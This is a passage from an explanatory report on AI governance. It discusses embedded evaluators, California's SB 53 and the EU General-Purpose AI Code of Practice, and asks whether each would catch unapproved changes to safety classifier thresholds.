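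Anthropic has also committed to *embedded evaluators*, independent people with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. It set a deadline of 15 December 2026 for a policy proposal on how governments could support them, covering their funding, access and independence. The main advantage for change control would be that the evaluator could choose what to examine. METR had to ask for evidence and received some of it in summary. An embedded evaluator with suitable access could pick a server and an hour without warning, look up the threshold, and ask to see the approval. People who work alongside a company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions, so it is important that someone other than the company pays them and can replace them.

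### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. Within 30 days of making a material change to the framework, the company must publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The law doesn't require an independent audit.

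SB 53 holds companies to the safety frameworks they publish, so it covers code changes only if a company's framework does. A company that promises in its framework to have two people approve every change to a safety classifier may be breaking the law if it lets one engineer change the threshold alone. The same conduct probably breaches no promise if the framework doesn't mention code changes, which gives companies some reason to keep their frameworks vague. The law partly offsets this by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about how a company is implementing its framework, and by protecting certain employees who report serious risks.

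The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. As Gomez and colleagues explain, commitment 8 requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether their processes for managing systemic risk are adequate, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. A company can give the job to internal audit or to an outside firm.

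This commitment comes closer to an audit duty than SB 53 does, because someone has to examine the processes, not only describe them. A competent assessor would probably look at change control to find out who can weaken a safeguard. But the commitment doesn't require the assessor to trace individual changes, sample approvals or compare running versions with approved ones. A company could satisfy its board with a review of written procedures, and the board might never learn that the value on the servers differed from the approved one.
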